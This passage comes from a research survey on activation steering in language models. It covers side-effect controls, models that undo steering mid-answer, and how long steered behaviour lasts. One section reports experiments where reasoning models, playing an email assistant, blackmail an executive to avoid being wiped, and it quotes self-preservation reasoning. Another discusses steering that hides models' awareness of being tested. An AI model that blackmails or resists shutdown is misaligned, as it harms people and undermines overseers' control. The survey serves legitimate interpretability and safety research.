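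This pattern is compatible with competition, in which weakening one language lets a stronger one take over, but it does not show that the stronger language was already active before the edit. Weixiang Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2025, reported gains in accuracy and language after tuning the strengths for each language. Punglia and colleagues applied each setting uniformly to all languages, so their results do not overturn that finding.

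The edit also failed to remove the information it targeted. After Punglia and colleagues deleted the language directions completely, a new probe trained on what was left still identified the language more than 99.7% of the time.

### Related behaviour and other models

General tests of fluency and knowledge would miss many side effects of this kind, because they don't measure behaviour close to the target. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, usually through fluency or performance on standard tests. One tested control specificity, another did so in part, and none tested robust specificity.

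Goyal and Daumé also tried to steer models to rely on a supplied document when it contradicts what the models learned in training. The control test checked whether a model could still answer from memory when there was no document, and the robustness test checked whether it ignored irrelevant or misleading documents. As with overrefusal, steering achieved its aim and largely passed the general and control tests but failed the robustness test. A vector that makes a model rely on a particular document may be hard to separate from one that makes it rely on any document.

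Success on one model is also weak evidence about others. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) note in *Steering off Course* that earlier studies mostly reported results for a few models. They tested up to 36 and found that the effectiveness of steering varied considerably between them. In Kang and Kim's smaller comparison, Directer's gain on IFEval was 0.3 points for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 3.2 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Putting asterisks around the instruction in the prompt also had mixed results, helping Llama-3.1-8B but lowering the scores of all three Qwen models.

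### Controls for a claim of fidelity

Showing that an intervention works as intended requires at least four controls: a random vector of equal size, a range of strengths, a prompting baseline and measures of off-target behaviour.

A random vector can change behaviour as much as the targeted direction, as it did in Okcu and colleagues' agent. If the steering strength depends on the current activation, as in Stolfo and colleagues' format experiments, the random vector should match the steering vector's size at every token. Testing several random vectors is better than testing one, because a single vector may be unusually harmless or harmful.

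A random vector can be too weak a control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with any given direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so it barely overlaps with the directions the model uses most. Punglia and colleagues found that deleting random directions left their original language probe with perfect accuracy, whereas deleting the language directions reduced its accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of four models. But deleting the directions in which activations varied most, which they had found without any language labels, also disrupted the probe badly in those three models. The comparison with random directions therefore didn't establish that the effect was specific to the language directions, and a direction of high variance is a stricter control.

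A steering method tested at only one strength can look useful or harmful, depending on the strength chosen. When Kang and Kim steered a fixed number of layers throughout the reply, steering one or two slightly improved IFEval accuracy, but steering many more sharply reduced it. Researchers should choose the strength on separate data, since the best of many settings will look good partly by chance. They can compare two methods fairly by following Li and colleagues and testing both at an equal loss of general ability.

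*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* recommends baseline comparisons as one of four improvements, and a prompt is the obvious baseline for an instruction. In Punglia and colleagues' study, prompting another model, GLM-Z1, with English worked examples and an explicit instruction to answer in the problem's language raised its accuracy from 70.76% to 74.62% and the share of answers in the right language from 94.53% to 97.02%. An intervention on activations would have to improve on these results, or offer some other advantage, to justify the extra effort.

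*SteeringControl* (2025) steers one behaviour at a time and measures unintended changes in the others. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses 11 measures, including whether the reply still addresses the request, how fluent it is, and how the model performs on tests of knowledge, truthfulness and social bias. Checking whether the reply addresses the request is especially useful for instruction vectors, because a reply can be fluent and correctly formatted without answering the question.

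Multiple-choice tests can still miss changes in what a model writes. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* describes a distilled model (one trained on another model's outputs) that became less likely to endorse statements against LGBTQ rights in a test of single-token answers. A comparison of its longer answers also found promotional content, occasional hate speech and a greater willingness to treat deception as a means to an end, none of which showed up clearly in the single-token scores. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* recommends tests with open-ended questions, agents and multi-turn conversations, where a vector that works in the first reply may not keep working.

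## Models that undo an intervention within one answer

The effect of steering can also wear off before a model finishes its first reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic while the models answered simple questions. One model sometimes stopped, wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, even though the steering was still active at every token. McKenzie and colleagues call this *endogenous steering resistance*. It is visible in the text, unlike self-repair after an ablation, which happens inside the network.

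### Pushing an answer off topic

The experiment used 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or organise a closet. For each answer, McKenzie and colleagues picked an SAE latent unrelated to the question, for example one for cookery terms, and added its vector to the residual stream at one layer for every token the model generated. They excluded the 100 latents that were most active when the model answered the same question normally. Where the latents had labels, they also dropped the more abstract half, because models struggle to recognise steering towards an abstract concept as abnormal. For example, an answer that becomes oddly diplomatic is less obviously wrong than one that turns to Hawaiian tourism.

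Weak steering changed almost nothing and strong steering turned the text into nonsense, so the team set the strength separately for each latent, aiming for first attempts that scored 30 out of 100 on average. Few answers scored near 30, since most either stayed largely on topic or went completely off topic.

A separate judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts and scored each attempt from 0 to 100 for how well it addressed the question and avoided the steered topic. It counted a new attempt only if the answering model explicitly wrote that it was starting over. An answer with more than one attempt contains a restart, and the restart succeeds if it improves on the first attempt's score. When four other models judged a sample of 1,000 answers, the judges agreed 90% to 96% of the time on whether an answer contained a restart.

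In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while the steering pushed it towards human body positions. Its first attempt discussed standing, sitting and lying, and scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave an explanation of probability that scored 75. The second attempt lost marks partly for mentioning Snell's law, a rule from optics. McKenzie and colleagues interpret this mention as a leftover effect of the steering.

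### How often models recover

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, apart from the first row, which covers all the models:

| Condition | Answers with a restart | Answers with a successful restart |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0% | 0% |
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |
| Steering, with 26 selected latents ablated | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with random latents ablated | 7.9% | 4.2% |

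The 3.8% is about 185 of 4,877 answers. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart, so restarts are not normal behaviour for these models. They also don't depend on SAE latents, since 3.6% of answers contained a successful restart when the team steered with vectors derived from random Wikipedia article titles.

The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and the versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each recovered in under 1% of answers. Most of the team works at AE Studio, whose article *Endogenous Steering Resistance* (Hodgeson, 2026) mentions evidence that the effect scales with model size. The paper is more careful and says that the effect of size cannot be separated from that of architecture or training in its five models. Its setup may also have favoured the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B. The team steered that model at layer 33 because the results there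 were better, although the SAE came from layer 50, and acknowledges that this choice could introduce bias.

To see how recovery depends on steering strength, McKenzie and colleagues also applied the same strength to every latent and varied it over ten levels. Restarts peaked at 2.7% of answers and successful restarts at 1.0%, both at a strength slightly below the one that gave an average score of 30. A peak in the middle makes sense, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering leaves the model unable to write a coherent correction. The peak's exact position is uncertain because it rests on few cases. With about 226 answers at each level, the percentages correspond to roughly six restarts, of which two succeeded.

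### Making restarts more or less common

Restarts became four times as common when the prompt told the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. About half of them succeeded with or without this instruction, so the model tried to correct itself more often but did not get better at it. The instruction was the most effective of six that the team tried, so the figures may slightly overstate the effect. Part of the increase is presumably ordinary instruction following, since the model was told to do something close to restarting. If so, a written instruction can still influence a model while a vector is pushing it in another direction.

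The team also looked for latents that contribute to restarts. They paired each question with its own answer and with an answer to a different question, then selected 26 latents whose activity differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts by 25% while barely changing the average score of first attempts. Zeroing three random sets of latents, matched for how often and how strongly they are active, did not reduce restarts. The selected latents therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts still occurred without them.

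The role of these latents is less clear. Eighteen were at least slightly more active on mismatched answers, as expected of a detector for off-topic text, but the other eight were less active. On 20 new questions, 5.0% of answers contained successful restarts without ablation. Ablating the eighteen reduced this to 3.3%, ablating the eight to 2.9%, and ablating all 26 to 3.8%. Ablating all 26 therefore produced a drop of 24%, although the paper gives the range for all three tests as 30% to 45%. With about 240 answers per condition, the four rates represent 12, eight, seven and nine successes, too few to show which group matters more.

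McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to restart, by fine-tuning it on synthetic answers that go off topic, admit the error and start again. They did not train it to write the off-topic part. The more of these examples they used, the more often the model restarted under steering, but the share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same. Steering was off during this training, so training with it on might still raise that share.

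### What triggers a restart

A restart might mean that the model detects the added vector, or only that it has read its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering, so there was no vector to detect.

The unsteered model still restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, so the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart. About 95% of those restarts succeeded. The steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of its restarts succeeded.

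This comparison exaggerates the difference in how often the steered and unsteered models restart. The team needed questions that had produced long stretches of off-topic text, which excluded those where the steered model had corrected itself early. In the main experiment, the steered model restarted in 7.4% of answers, within the range for the unsteered model. The two differ much more in how often they succeed, which suggests that steering makes a correction harder to carry out.

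The second control tested whether the on-topic sentences a model writes after correcting itself are enough to keep it on topic despite the vector. Using 447 successful restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an on-topic opening written without steering and scored how it continued under steering. Each opening was as long as the text that had followed the original correction.

| Steered text | Average score |
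|---|---|
| Written with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| Written after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

Recent on-topic text accounts for a little under half of the improvement. The team offers several explanations for the rest. The correction might be more useful context than a generic opening, perhaps because it marks the earlier text as a mistake, or the act of correcting might activate components that counteract the vector. The 26 latents stayed about twice as active after a correction as in answers that needed none, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

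Part of the gap may also come from how the team chose the 447 cases. They included a case only if the restart had improved the score, but they didn't filter the continuations of supplied openings this way. Some of the 54.5 may therefore reflect lucky continuations. The team could remove this advantage by generating the text after each correction several times under the same steering and counting the failures too.

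### Self-monitoring and silent recovery

These results support self-monitoring only in the modest sense that a model reacts to an error in text it has already written. They partly fit the competition hypothesis, because the question's pathway remains usable while the vector dominates the answer, and that pathway can regain control without any change in the steering. But the off-topic text helps trigger the recovery, so a suppressed pathway growing stronger by itself does not fully explain it.

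In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested a stronger kind of self-monitoring by training seven models to report whether a vector had been added to their activations and which concept it represented. Before training, the models detected at most 8.1% of the added vectors. Afterwards, the best one detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, with no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

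A model that can report an intervention may be no better at undoing it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added vectors to steer five models towards a wrong answer to a factual question. The versions trained to detect steering gave that answer between 4 and 25 percentage points more often than the untrained versions. This was partly because strong steering often made the untrained models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training may also have weakened the models in other ways, since one trained model complied with 23% of harmful requests without steering, up from 1%.

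McKenzie and colleagues' rates exclude silent recovery, in which a model returns to the question without announcing it. They tried a second judge that looked for gradual returns, but did not use its scores as evidence because a human who marked a sample disagreed with it badly. Answers that the judge gave at least 8 out of 10 for recovery received an average of 3.3 from the human, and some had never gone off topic. The 3.8% is the share of answers with a successful, announced restart, so the true rate of recovery could be higher. The smaller models might also recover more often than they appear to, if they are less likely to announce it.

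### Removing a sentence from a model's reasoning

A model can also undo a change to its written reasoning. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied this in four reasoning models, each playing an AI assistant with access to a company's email. The assistant learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. For each model, the researchers collected 20 reasoning traces that ended in blackmail. For each sentence they chose to study, they cut the trace just before it and had the model write the rest again 100 times.

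A single cut often fails to remove an idea, because the model writes it again a little later. Macar and colleagues measure this with *resilience*, the number of times an idea returns before it stays away. After each cut, a program looks for the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the two are similar enough, it cuts the trace at the new sentence and the model continues from there. If the threat to expose the affair comes back after the first and second cuts but not after the third, its resilience is 2.

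A sentence's *effect* is how much the final outcome changes when its content is missing from the entire trace. Macar and colleagues sort the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and compare how often each occurs with and without the content. They measure the difference as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the frequencies are the same.

Statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their effect was only 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan were harder to remove and had larger effects. Deleting a plan leaves in place the emails and earlier reasoning that suggested it, so the model can easily arrive at it again. A remark about survival seems less necessary to what follows.

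The larger effect of planning sentences may come partly from how the researchers measure it. To find traces without the content, they keep only those in which nothing similar appears later. If the sentence is a plan to threaten Kyle, this rule mostly keeps traces in which the model does something else, and these would naturally contain less blackmail. The rule doesn't inflate the effect of self-preservation sentences in this way, so their tiny effect is the more convincing result. However, Macar and colleagues caution that their method examines only the text and might miss a motive that doesn't appear there.

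### Inserted and resampled sentences

Researchers often test a model's reasoning by inserting a sentence into it. Macar and colleagues compared this with *resampling*, in which the model generates many possible next sentences and the researchers keep those with the meaning they want. For both methods, they used sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from a different reasoning trace by the same model.

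Inserted sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average, and in no consistent direction. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The immediate reactions to the two kinds of sentence differed far less. The table shows how the text just after each sentence related to the text just before it.

| Sentence | No effect | Acknowledged, same plan | Change of plan |
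|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| From another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

An inserted sentence often briefly changed the model's plan without preventing blackmail. The model may have returned to the original plan later, or the new plan may have been no better. In one trace, the model was considering Kyle's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model changed its plan, but not in the way the sentence was meant to change it. It considered telling others about the affair so that Kyle would lose his position before he could carry out the wipe.

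Inserted and resampled sentences probably differ in effect in large part because of how well they fit the surrounding text. When the researchers inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence on Kyle's passcode, the model carried on about his keycard. When the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" followed the idea that someone else might use Kyle's passcode to interfere, the model dropped the idea and considered writing to the board about the business risks of the shutdown. The text before the new sentence is the same in both methods, so the model's activations up to that point are also the same, and only the added words can account for a different continuation. But resampling also requires the model to generate an expression of doubt at that point, so the two methods may not cover exactly the same places in the reasoning.

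Resampling was not better in every respect in mathematics. On one set of problems, resampled sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context. In Okcu and colleagues' grid experiment, an added sentence also often changed the agent's move, but that sentence endorsed one specific move, whereas the sentences here mostly expressed general doubt. A small effect from inserted text is therefore weak evidence that a line of reasoning doesn't matter, because the inserted sentence may just have been easy for the model to ignore.

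### Will stronger models resist steering?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an online post, argues that steering works only within a range of strengths. If the steering is too weak, the model recovers from it, and if it is too strong, the model loses its abilities. The post predicts that models will recover from stronger steering as they get better at understanding their own text, which would raise the minimum strength that works. If the maximum doesn't rise as fast, the range will narrow until no strength works.

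The post tests this on Gemma 3 models of several sizes, using the question "What type of bird is a caracara?" The answer is a falcon, and the steering vector pushed the models towards "owl". The post also tests the steered models on five simple programming problems to detect a loss of ability. The smaller models had a range of strengths at which they said "owl" and could still program. The larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the range was again narrower for the larger of these.

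The test was small, with three questions and one vector for each, and its measure of ability was coarse, since each failed problem lowered the score by 20 percentage points. The author also doubts that self-monitoring caused the result, and suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly across their layers, so a single vector cannot easily override them. In that case, the vector would be competing with a strong pathway from the start, and the model would not be recovering from the intervention. Facts may also be unusually hard to steer. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours, including personality traits and writing styles, and found that steering success varied greatly by type of behaviour.

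McKenzie and colleagues' recovery rates give the argument only limited support. Their largest model was the only one that recovered noticeably, as the argument predicts, but more than 96% of its steered answers contained no successful restart. They also adjusted the steering strength until every model's first attempts scored about 30. This makes the recovery rates easier to compare, but it removes differences in how hard the models were to push off topic. The rates therefore provide little evidence about the width of the window.

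Other comparisons of model size disagree. In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that steering changed refusals less in larger models. They suspect that the additional computation after the steered layer outweighs the vector's effect, but their curve is based on three models from 2023. Size made little difference in Fonseca Rivera and Africa's untrained Qwen 2.5 models, where steering produced the intended wrong answer in 24.2% of trials at 7 billion parameters and 21.2% at 32 billion. Maar and colleagues found no sign in their rhyming experiments that larger models were harder to steer. A commenter on the post who used a different steering method on Gemma 3 models with up to 12 billion parameters also reported no clear barrier to steering.

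To test the argument properly, researchers would have to measure the window itself in models of different sizes. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, offers a way to do this. For each behaviour, Raj looks for the steering strength that has the largest effect while keeping the loss of accuracy on three standard tests within a fixed limit, then checks that strength on new data. On the new data, 37.5% of the chosen settings still had their effect and stayed within the limit when it was one percentage point, and 72.7% did when it was three. A usable window can be narrow even in a small model. All four of Raj's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results do not show whether the window shrinks as models get larger.

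The post is especially concerned with steering that makes a model less aware that it is being tested, because developers use it to check whether good behaviour in tests is genuine. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing that model's representations of being tested modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, such as cooperation with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other evaluations. In February 2026, steering could therefore still change a leading model's behaviour, but the modest effect could mean either that the model partly resisted the steering or that its awareness of being tested had made little difference.

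## How long a steered behaviour lasts across conversations and further training

A model sometimes recovers from steering within a few sentences, but most uses of steering need the effect to last much longer than one answer. Researchers test how long it lasts by adding the steering vector throughout a long conversation, by setting a behaviour once without reinforcing it, or by building the change into the model's weights and then training the model further.

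A steered behaviour can weaken for different reasons in each test. Steering applied at every token doesn't fade, but something else may offset it, or the text may become incoherent. A prompt given once can also lose influence as attention spreads over more text. Further training can weaken the behaviour by changing the model's weights.

### Conversations with the vector always on

Four studies reapplied the steering as the text grew. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) steered a model towards topics such as islands or textures. *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) gave two models an occupation, such as corporate lawyer. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) steered towards honesty or compassion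 while the system prompt called for the opposite. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) tried to stop a reasoning model from repeatedly checking its work within one long answer.

| Target | Model | Span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Qwen3-8B | 20 turns | On-topic, fluent replies fell from 93% to 80% |
| Occupation | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 turns | Role score fell from 2.42 to 2.32 out of 3 |
| Occupation | Llama-3.1-8B | 30 turns | Role score fell from 2.16 to 2.03 out of 3 |
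| Honesty or compassion | Llama-3.3-70B | 5 or 10 turns | Trait held, but a fixed push damaged the text |
| Less checking | Qwen3-1.7B | One answer | 45.8% fewer tokens on school mathematics |

The measures differ too much to rank the methods against each other. The comparisons within each study are more useful.

Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations per method. Each began with an ordinary request, followed by 19 fixed follow-ups that would suit any subject. Another language model rated every reply from 0 to 2 for the presence of the topic and for fluency, and a reply passed if it scored at least 1 on both. These are the averages for the first three and last three turns:

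| Method | On topic | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Standard difference of averages | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Principal components | 9% → 4% | 100% → 100% | 9% → 4% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The standard vector's combined score collapsed because the model fell into loops of repeated text, which made its replies less fluent. The topic still appeared as often at the end as at the start. With a system prompt, the replies stayed fluent, but the topic appeared less often by the end. Therefore, only the system prompt showed drift in the usual sense of a weakening instruction.

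The contrastive vector finished ahead of the prompt, 80% to 71%, but that is only about 72 passes against 64 in 90 replies (three turns in each of 30 conversations), and replies in the same conversation are not independent. The researchers also chose each method's settings by its performance on the first reply. With weaker steering, the standard vector might have scored lower at the start but higher at the end.

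### Why a cleaner vector may last longer

Any unwanted content in a steering vector enters the model again at every token. The contrastive method tries to remove this content before steering begins. It starts with the average activation for the target topic minus the average across all topics, then keeps only the part that lies along directions in which the target varies more than the other topics do. To find those directions, it computes

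A = S(target) − r × average of S(other topics)

Each matrix S measures how far a topic's activations spread from the common centre in each direction. The number r sets how heavily the method penalises directions in which the other topics vary. The method keeps only the few directions in which A is largest (its leading eigenvectors).

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by making about 90% of the examples come from one subject area. Without the filter, the vector pointed largely towards that subject area, with a cosine of 0.85, and its steering score fell by 46%. With the filter, the cosine was 0.07 and the score fell by 12%. This supports the claim that the filter removes unwanted content, but the experiment did not test long conversations. The evidence that cleaner vectors persist better comes from the 20-turn comparison, where the methods also differed in how well they steered the first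 reply.

### Starting level and rate of decline

The occupation experiment shows why one number can't describe persistence. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues built each role vector by subtracting the model's activations under its default prompt from those under a role prompt, using the same questions for both. They ran 18 conversations per condition, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how well it fitted the role.

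| Model | Condition | Turns 1–5 | Turns 26–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Role prompt | 2.37 | 2.19 |
| Qwen | Vector | 2.42 | 2.32 |
| Qwen | Prompt and vector | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| Llama | Role prompt | 2.44 | 2.11 |
| Llama | Vector | 2.16 | 2.03 |
| Llama | Prompt and vector | 2.44 | 2.24 |

On Qwen, the combination of prompt and vector declined significantly faster than the prompt alone, and its lead shrank from 0.25 points to 0.02 by the end. It was still the better choice for most of the conversation. Over the whole conversation, its share of successful answers, meaning coherent answers with a role score of 3, was 7.8 percentage points higher than the prompt's. The slope alone is therefore a misleading measure of whether adding the vector helped.

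On Llama, by contrast, the vector alone declined more slowly than the prompt, though the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). But only 11.1% of the vector's answers succeeded in the first turn, compared with 44.4% for the prompt, so it had less room to decline. Similarly, the principal-components method in the topic experiment lost only five percentage points because it started at 9%.

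Converting the losses to percentages of the starting level only partly solves the problem. The principal-components method lost over half of its starting level and the contrastive vector lost 14%, but a few replies can greatly change the figure for the principal-components method. Researchers need to report the starting level, the rate of decline and the average over the period that matters to users.

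The role scores also seem to have a practical minimum near 2. In tests of single answers, most replies to questions outside a role's field scored 2 in every condition. A drop from 2.37 to 2.19 may therefore be a larger loss of the role than it seems on a scale from 0 to 3.

Some evidence suggests that the effect of Qwen's steering vector lasted longer than that of its prompt. Over the last five turns, the vector's success rate was 13.3 percentage points higher than the prompt's. The team chose that period after seeing the first results and treats the lead as suggestive. Answer length could explain part of the lead, because answers that hit the 512-token limit counted as failures, and late in the conversation prompted answers hit it more often than steered ones. However, the lead remained when the team excluded those answers. The overall rates of decline did not differ reliably (p = 0.071),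 so the experiment does not establish that steering makes a role more persistent.

### Steering against an instruction that stays in the context

Herbster and colleagues included an explicit rival instruction, which the topic and occupation experiments lacked. In their honesty test, the system prompt instructed the model to conceal a failure, such as a security fault it had missed in a code review, while a simulated user asked about a different aspect of the failure in each of five turns. In the compassion test, the system prompt instructed the model to reply dismissively to a distressed user for ten turns.

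They compared a fixed push with two methods that act only when an activation seems misaligned. Let x be how far the activation extends along the steering direction. A classifier trained on examples of both behaviours supplies a boundary m. The fixed method adds the same amount to every x. The target method changes x to a chosen value s whenever x is below m. The mirror method instead computes

x′ = x + 2α(m − x), if x is below m

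At α = 1, this moves the activation as far above the boundary as it was below it. In an invented example, m is 4, s is 10 and the fixed push is 6:

| Original x | Fixed push | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 | 9 |

The last row matters most for a long conversation. Once the model's activations are on the desired side, the fixed method keeps shifting them, while the other two methods stop.

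All three methods kept the model honest over the five turns and compassionate over the ten. The fixed push led to the most repetition of sentences and phrases, and the mirror method led to the least. Replies under the fixed push also became less coherent during the ten-turn conversations. Some repetition is normal as a conversation gets longer, so Herbster and colleagues compared the steered replies with unsteered ones.

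The model thus did not go back to following the rival instruction while the vector stayed on, but this doesn't show that the instruction's pathway weakened. The model's own honest replies may also have helped keep it honest, since each one gives later replies an example to continue, and a model that has admitted half of a failure has less left to conceal. Switching the vector off after a few turns would show how well these replies keep the model honest on their own. If the model promptly returned to concealment, the rival instruction must have kept its influence throughout.

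### A push renewed at paragraph breaks

Vitenko left longer gaps between steering pushes. To find the steering direction, Vitenko used a trained model to describe activations in words, including a prediction of what would come next. Vitenko replaced predictions of doubt with predictions that the solution would continue, and a second model turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations. The steering direction was the difference between the two resulting activations, averaged over 35 points in one mathematical solution.

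Once the reasoning had reached 256 tokens, the program added a vector with the same norm as the activation at each paragraph break. It added nothing between breaks, so the vector could affect the rest of a paragraph only through the cache or the text already written. On the full GSM8K test of school mathematics, the intervention cut the number of tokens by 45.8% and accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, apparently because some of the checks the model no longer made were useful.

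Vitenko counts a paragraph as doubtful if its first sentence contains one of 13 English words or phrases, such as "Wait" or "Let me verify". With full-strength steering on hard problems, the smallest model switched to Chinese in 37% of attempts. The measure would miss any checking the model did in Chinese, so a lasting fall in detected doubt over a long answer could be larger than the actual fall in checking.

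### What accumulates in the cache

The effects of repeated steering can also accumulate through the key-value cache. When a program adds a vector to a token's activation at one layer, all later layers compute that token's keys and values from the changed activation. Later tokens attend to those entries, so they are affected by some of the earlier steering as well as their own.

The layers before the intervention store the same keys and values as they would for identical text without steering. This limits what the target and mirror methods can correct, because they rely on the activation at the steered layer. That activation reflects the text so far but not the changes that earlier steering made in later layers.

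Attention also limits the accumulation. Suppose that a conversation begins with 1,000 unsteered tokens and each turn adds 100 tokens from the user and 300 steered tokens from the model. If a head attends evenly to everything, the steered share after n turns is

300n / (1,000 + 400n)

The share is 21% after one turn, 50% after five and 67% after 20, and it cannot exceed 75%. The push collected within one head therefore grows quickly at first and then levels off. Several layers could compound the effect, because each collects information from states that earlier layers have already shifted. Real heads attend unevenly and may favour or ignore steered tokens.

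In a direct test, Sampedro Mazon and colleagues found that keeping the cache from earlier steered answers had no clear effect on persistence. Their main steering condition instead processed the conversation so far without the vector and steered only the answer in progress. The rates of decline in the two conditions were statistically indistinguishable on both models.

With only 18 conversations per condition, the test could have missed a moderate difference. Llama's role score fell by 0.27 with the old cache and by 0.13 without it. On Qwen, keeping the cache raised the share of late answers that hit the length limit from 8.9% to 23.3%, but on Llama the share was 3.3% either way.

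The topic experiment kept the cache for every method, and the contrastive vector still produced mostly fluent replies after 20 turns, so steered cache entries alone are not enough to ruin a conversation. They may have contributed to the collapse of replies under the standard vector, but repetition in the visible text is a simpler explanation. Once a phrase has appeared several times, attention heads that copy earlier text are more likely to produce it again, even if none of the cache entries were steered.

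The repetition that Herbster and colleagues measured fits both explanations. To separate them, researchers could give the model the text of a repetitive conversation without the vector and let it continue. Any repetition that remained would come from the text. McKenzie and colleagues used this kind of control to show that off-topic text alone can trigger a restart.

### A prompt or push given once

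The role and topic prompts described above appeared only once, at the start of the conversation, and both lost influence. Xenos and colleagues found that on-topic replies fell by 20 percentage points over 20 turns, even though most of the model's earlier replies had stayed on topic, which should have encouraged it to continue. The follow-up messages did not ask for a different topic, so an explicit competing instruction is an unlikely cause, but the model's ordinary way of answering could still have competed with the prompt.

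With the contrastive vector on, the topic stayed in nearly every reply to the same follow-ups, so the model could still produce it late in the conversation. Like the earlier gains from steering, this result fits both the fading and the competition hypotheses.

The effect of adding a vector to the activations once should be harder to sustain than that of a prompt, because it affects fewer tokens. It can still work over short distances. In Maar and colleagues' rhyming experiment, adding a vector at one token changed the next line of verse, partly because later attention heads attended to that token. None of the conversation experiments above adds a vector only to the opening prompt and measures its effect over many turns.

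One way to keep an instruction from losing influence is to refer back to it at every token, which *DIAL* (2026) does with a small network added to an otherwise unchanged model. The network attends to the instruction's stored activations and the 16 most recent steered activations, then computes how far to move the current one. Because it attends to a fixed number of activations, a longer conversation adds nothing that competes with the instruction for attention, at least inside the added network.

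The method also lets a user choose how strongly the instruction should apply. During training, it aims for a mixture of the model's predictions with and without the instruction. For a choice between two responses, the mixture is

log odds at level α = log odds without instruction + α × change caused by instruction

At α = 1, this is ordinary prompting. Suppose that the log odds of the instructed response are −1 without the instruction and +1 with it, so the instruction raises them by 2. The probability of the response is then 73% at α = 1 and 95% at α = 2. If the instruction later raises the log odds by only 1, the probability falls to 50% at α = 1 and to 73% at α = 2.

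The multiplier amplifies the instruction's remaining influence, so a fixed level would not keep the behaviour constant if that influence shrank. *DIAL* trains its network on pairs of one instruction and one request, which doesn't directly teach the network to hold a level across many turns.

A slow decline is hard to measure in a property that varies by degree, such as how strongly a model expresses a personal value. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as steerable if its reply expresses a requested value at about the requested intensity. A prompt might ask for strong support for fairness but only mild support for tradition. If the support for fairness later slipped to moderate, the model would still pass a yes-or-no test for that value.

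Asking a language model to rate a text gives unstable scores. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the rating prompt changed the score by an average of 3.6 points on a scale from −10 to 10, and that different models' scores for the same text had opposite signs in 48% of cases. This noise could easily hide a decline of one or two points.

They therefore ask models which of two texts expresses a value more strongly. A statistical model turns many such comparisons into scores. If texts A and B have scores a and b before rescaling,

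probability that A ranks above B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, A has a 73% chance of ranking higher. To score a new reply, the method ranks it against reference texts with known scores. Ranking reduced the average change from rewording to 2.3 points and disagreements over sign to 29%. The method is still noisy, so a study of drift would need repeated conversations and the same reference texts at every turn.

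### Building the change into the weights

Steering can be written into a model's weights instead of being applied while the model runs. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them on other data, much as customers might fine-tune a model that a company has released.

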